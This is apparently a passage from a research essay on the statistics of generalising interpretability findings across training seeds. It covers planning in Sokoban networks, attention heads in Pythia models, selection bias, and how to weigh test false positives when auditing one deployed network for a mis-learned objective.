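A single negative result is equally weak evidence. If one run fails to learn planning, the acquisition rate could still be as high as 95%, since a training setup with that rate would fail one time in twenty. If eleven runs all fail, the upper bound by the same standard is 24%. Neither result shows that the architecture can't plan, which would have to be true of every possible run.

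It is also hard to show that a particular network doesn't plan. Bush and colleagues' agent stored its plan as a map, so if they had looked only for a list of upcoming actions, they might have concluded that it had no plan.

If a test misses some planners, a claim that planning is common is safer than it looks, but a claim that planning is rare is less safe. According to Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, the share of a population that would give a true positive result is a lower bound on the share that has the effect, because some effects are too small to detect. If a test detects only half of all planners, eleven failures in a row are compatible with an acquisition rate as high as about 48%, compared with 24% if the test detects every planner.

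### When the bounds apply

All these calculations assume that researchers choose runs without regard to how they turned out, but often they don't. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes training with five seeds and reporting only the run with the best validation score. This is a sensible way to find out what a method can achieve. But if one run in five learned to plan and planners scored highest, the best of five would have a 67% chance of being a planner. Someone who looked inside that network would probably find planning and could easily overestimate how common it was.

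Selecting a run because it played well doesn't weaken the claim that a network of this kind can plan. A researcher trying to show that planners exist can reasonably study the runs most likely to contain one. But a claim about a typical run requires studying all the runs, or a random sample of them, without excluding those that played badly.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the language models available to study are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. A result that holds for every downloadable model may therefore not hold for models that nobody had a reason to train or release.

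The recipe must also stay the same. In Frydenlund's experiments with three arms and whole arms shuffled, putting the query before the graph instead of after it raised the number of successes from 4 of 11 to 11 of 11. The second recipe's lower bound of 76% would be badly misleading if applied to the first. Pooling the Sokoban networks of different research groups has the same problem, because the networks differed in their inputs and length of training. If they all plan, that is good evidence that planning survives those changes, but they aren't a sample from any single recipe.

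The correction for false positives also assumes that the test's errors are independent across runs. Suppose a training recipe reliably produces stored reactions that a particular probe misclassifies as planning. Every run would then pass, and 59 successes would show only that the recipe reliably produces false positives on that probe.

### Can a detailed explanation make up for few runs?

One measurement is sometimes enough to support a general claim. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper doesn't need to test more, because earlier work has shown that the melting point hardly varies between pure samples. Researchers could generalise from one training run in the same way if they had good reason to expect other runs to give similar results.

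A mathematical proof can provide such a reason. Ye and colleagues proved a limit on how far a simplified transformer can follow a path, and this limit holds for every seed, so nobody needs to estimate it from a sample. No one has proved anything comparable about planning in a DRC, but its architecture makes it likely that any DRC that plans will extend its paths one square at a time, so we can reasonably be more confident of this than the 47% bound suggests. The architecture gives much less reason to expect that every DRC will learn to plan, or that every DRC that plans will discard blocked routes in the same way.

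A detailed explanation of one network can also indicate which features are likely to vary between seeds. The slight bias towards "down" that breaks ties in the original Sokoban network is probably an accident of the seed, since nothing obvious about the game favours down over right. The kernels that extend paths are more likely to recur, because a network with this architecture would struggle to connect boxes to targets without something like them.

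Knowing exactly how one mechanism works doesn't show that other mechanisms are rare. A complete description of a network that adds numbers by the clock method would not have revealed that other networks use the pizza method, if the two methods really are different.

In language models, some features of a mechanism can be much more stable across seeds than others. Trott studied previous-token attention heads in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. The heads appeared at almost the same point in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps, but their position was less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models of the same size learning to interpret ambiguous words. Performance developed in much the same way across seeds, but the key attention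 heads formed in different layers. Someone who had studied only one seed might have correctly predicted when the heads would appear in another but looked for them in the wrong layer. Trott measured only where the heads attended, though, so it isn't certain that they did the same job in every seed.

The calculation can include background knowledge. Someone who starts by treating every acquisition rate as equally likely should, after one success, be 95% sure that the rate is above 22%. Someone with strong evidence that runs rarely differ could justify a much higher figure. Most of that extra confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so a paper that generalises from one run should state that evidence.

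### Auditing one deployed network

A safety audit usually concerns a network that people are about to use, so it matters how that particular network works. Trott distinguishes research that describes individual cases from research that seeks general laws, and accepts that the first kind need not generalise. An audit of one network is research of the first kind. Even if 19 out of 20 seeds produce a harmless network, people who use the twentieth could still be harmed.

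In the red-door example, suppose that 10% of training runs produce agents that look for red things instead of doors. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of these agents, but also 5% of the agents that look for doors. Out of 1,000 agents, the test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45. A flagged agent would therefore have a two-thirds chance of being one that looks for red things, compared with 10% before the test. Among the 865 agents that passed, only 10, or about 1%, would look for red things.

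The average over seeds provides the starting estimate, but testing the network itself changes that estimate far more. If further training runs showed that the share of red-seekers was 15% instead of 10%, the risk for a network that passed the test would rise only from 1.2% to 1.8%. An auditor with a limited budget would usually do better to run a second, different test on the deployed network than to train more copies of it.

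Networks trained from other seeds are still useful for checking the test. Auditors have to measure the 90% and 5% figures on networks whose objectives they already know, so they can't get them from the deployed network alone. They also need to locate the relevant channels or heads again in the deployed network before they can trust a clean result.

The acquisition rate matters more to a developer who has not yet trained the network or who plans to retrain it regularly. If a training recipe produces a dangerous objective in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten retrainings will produce one. A clean audit of the first network does not cover the other nine, so each needs its own audit.
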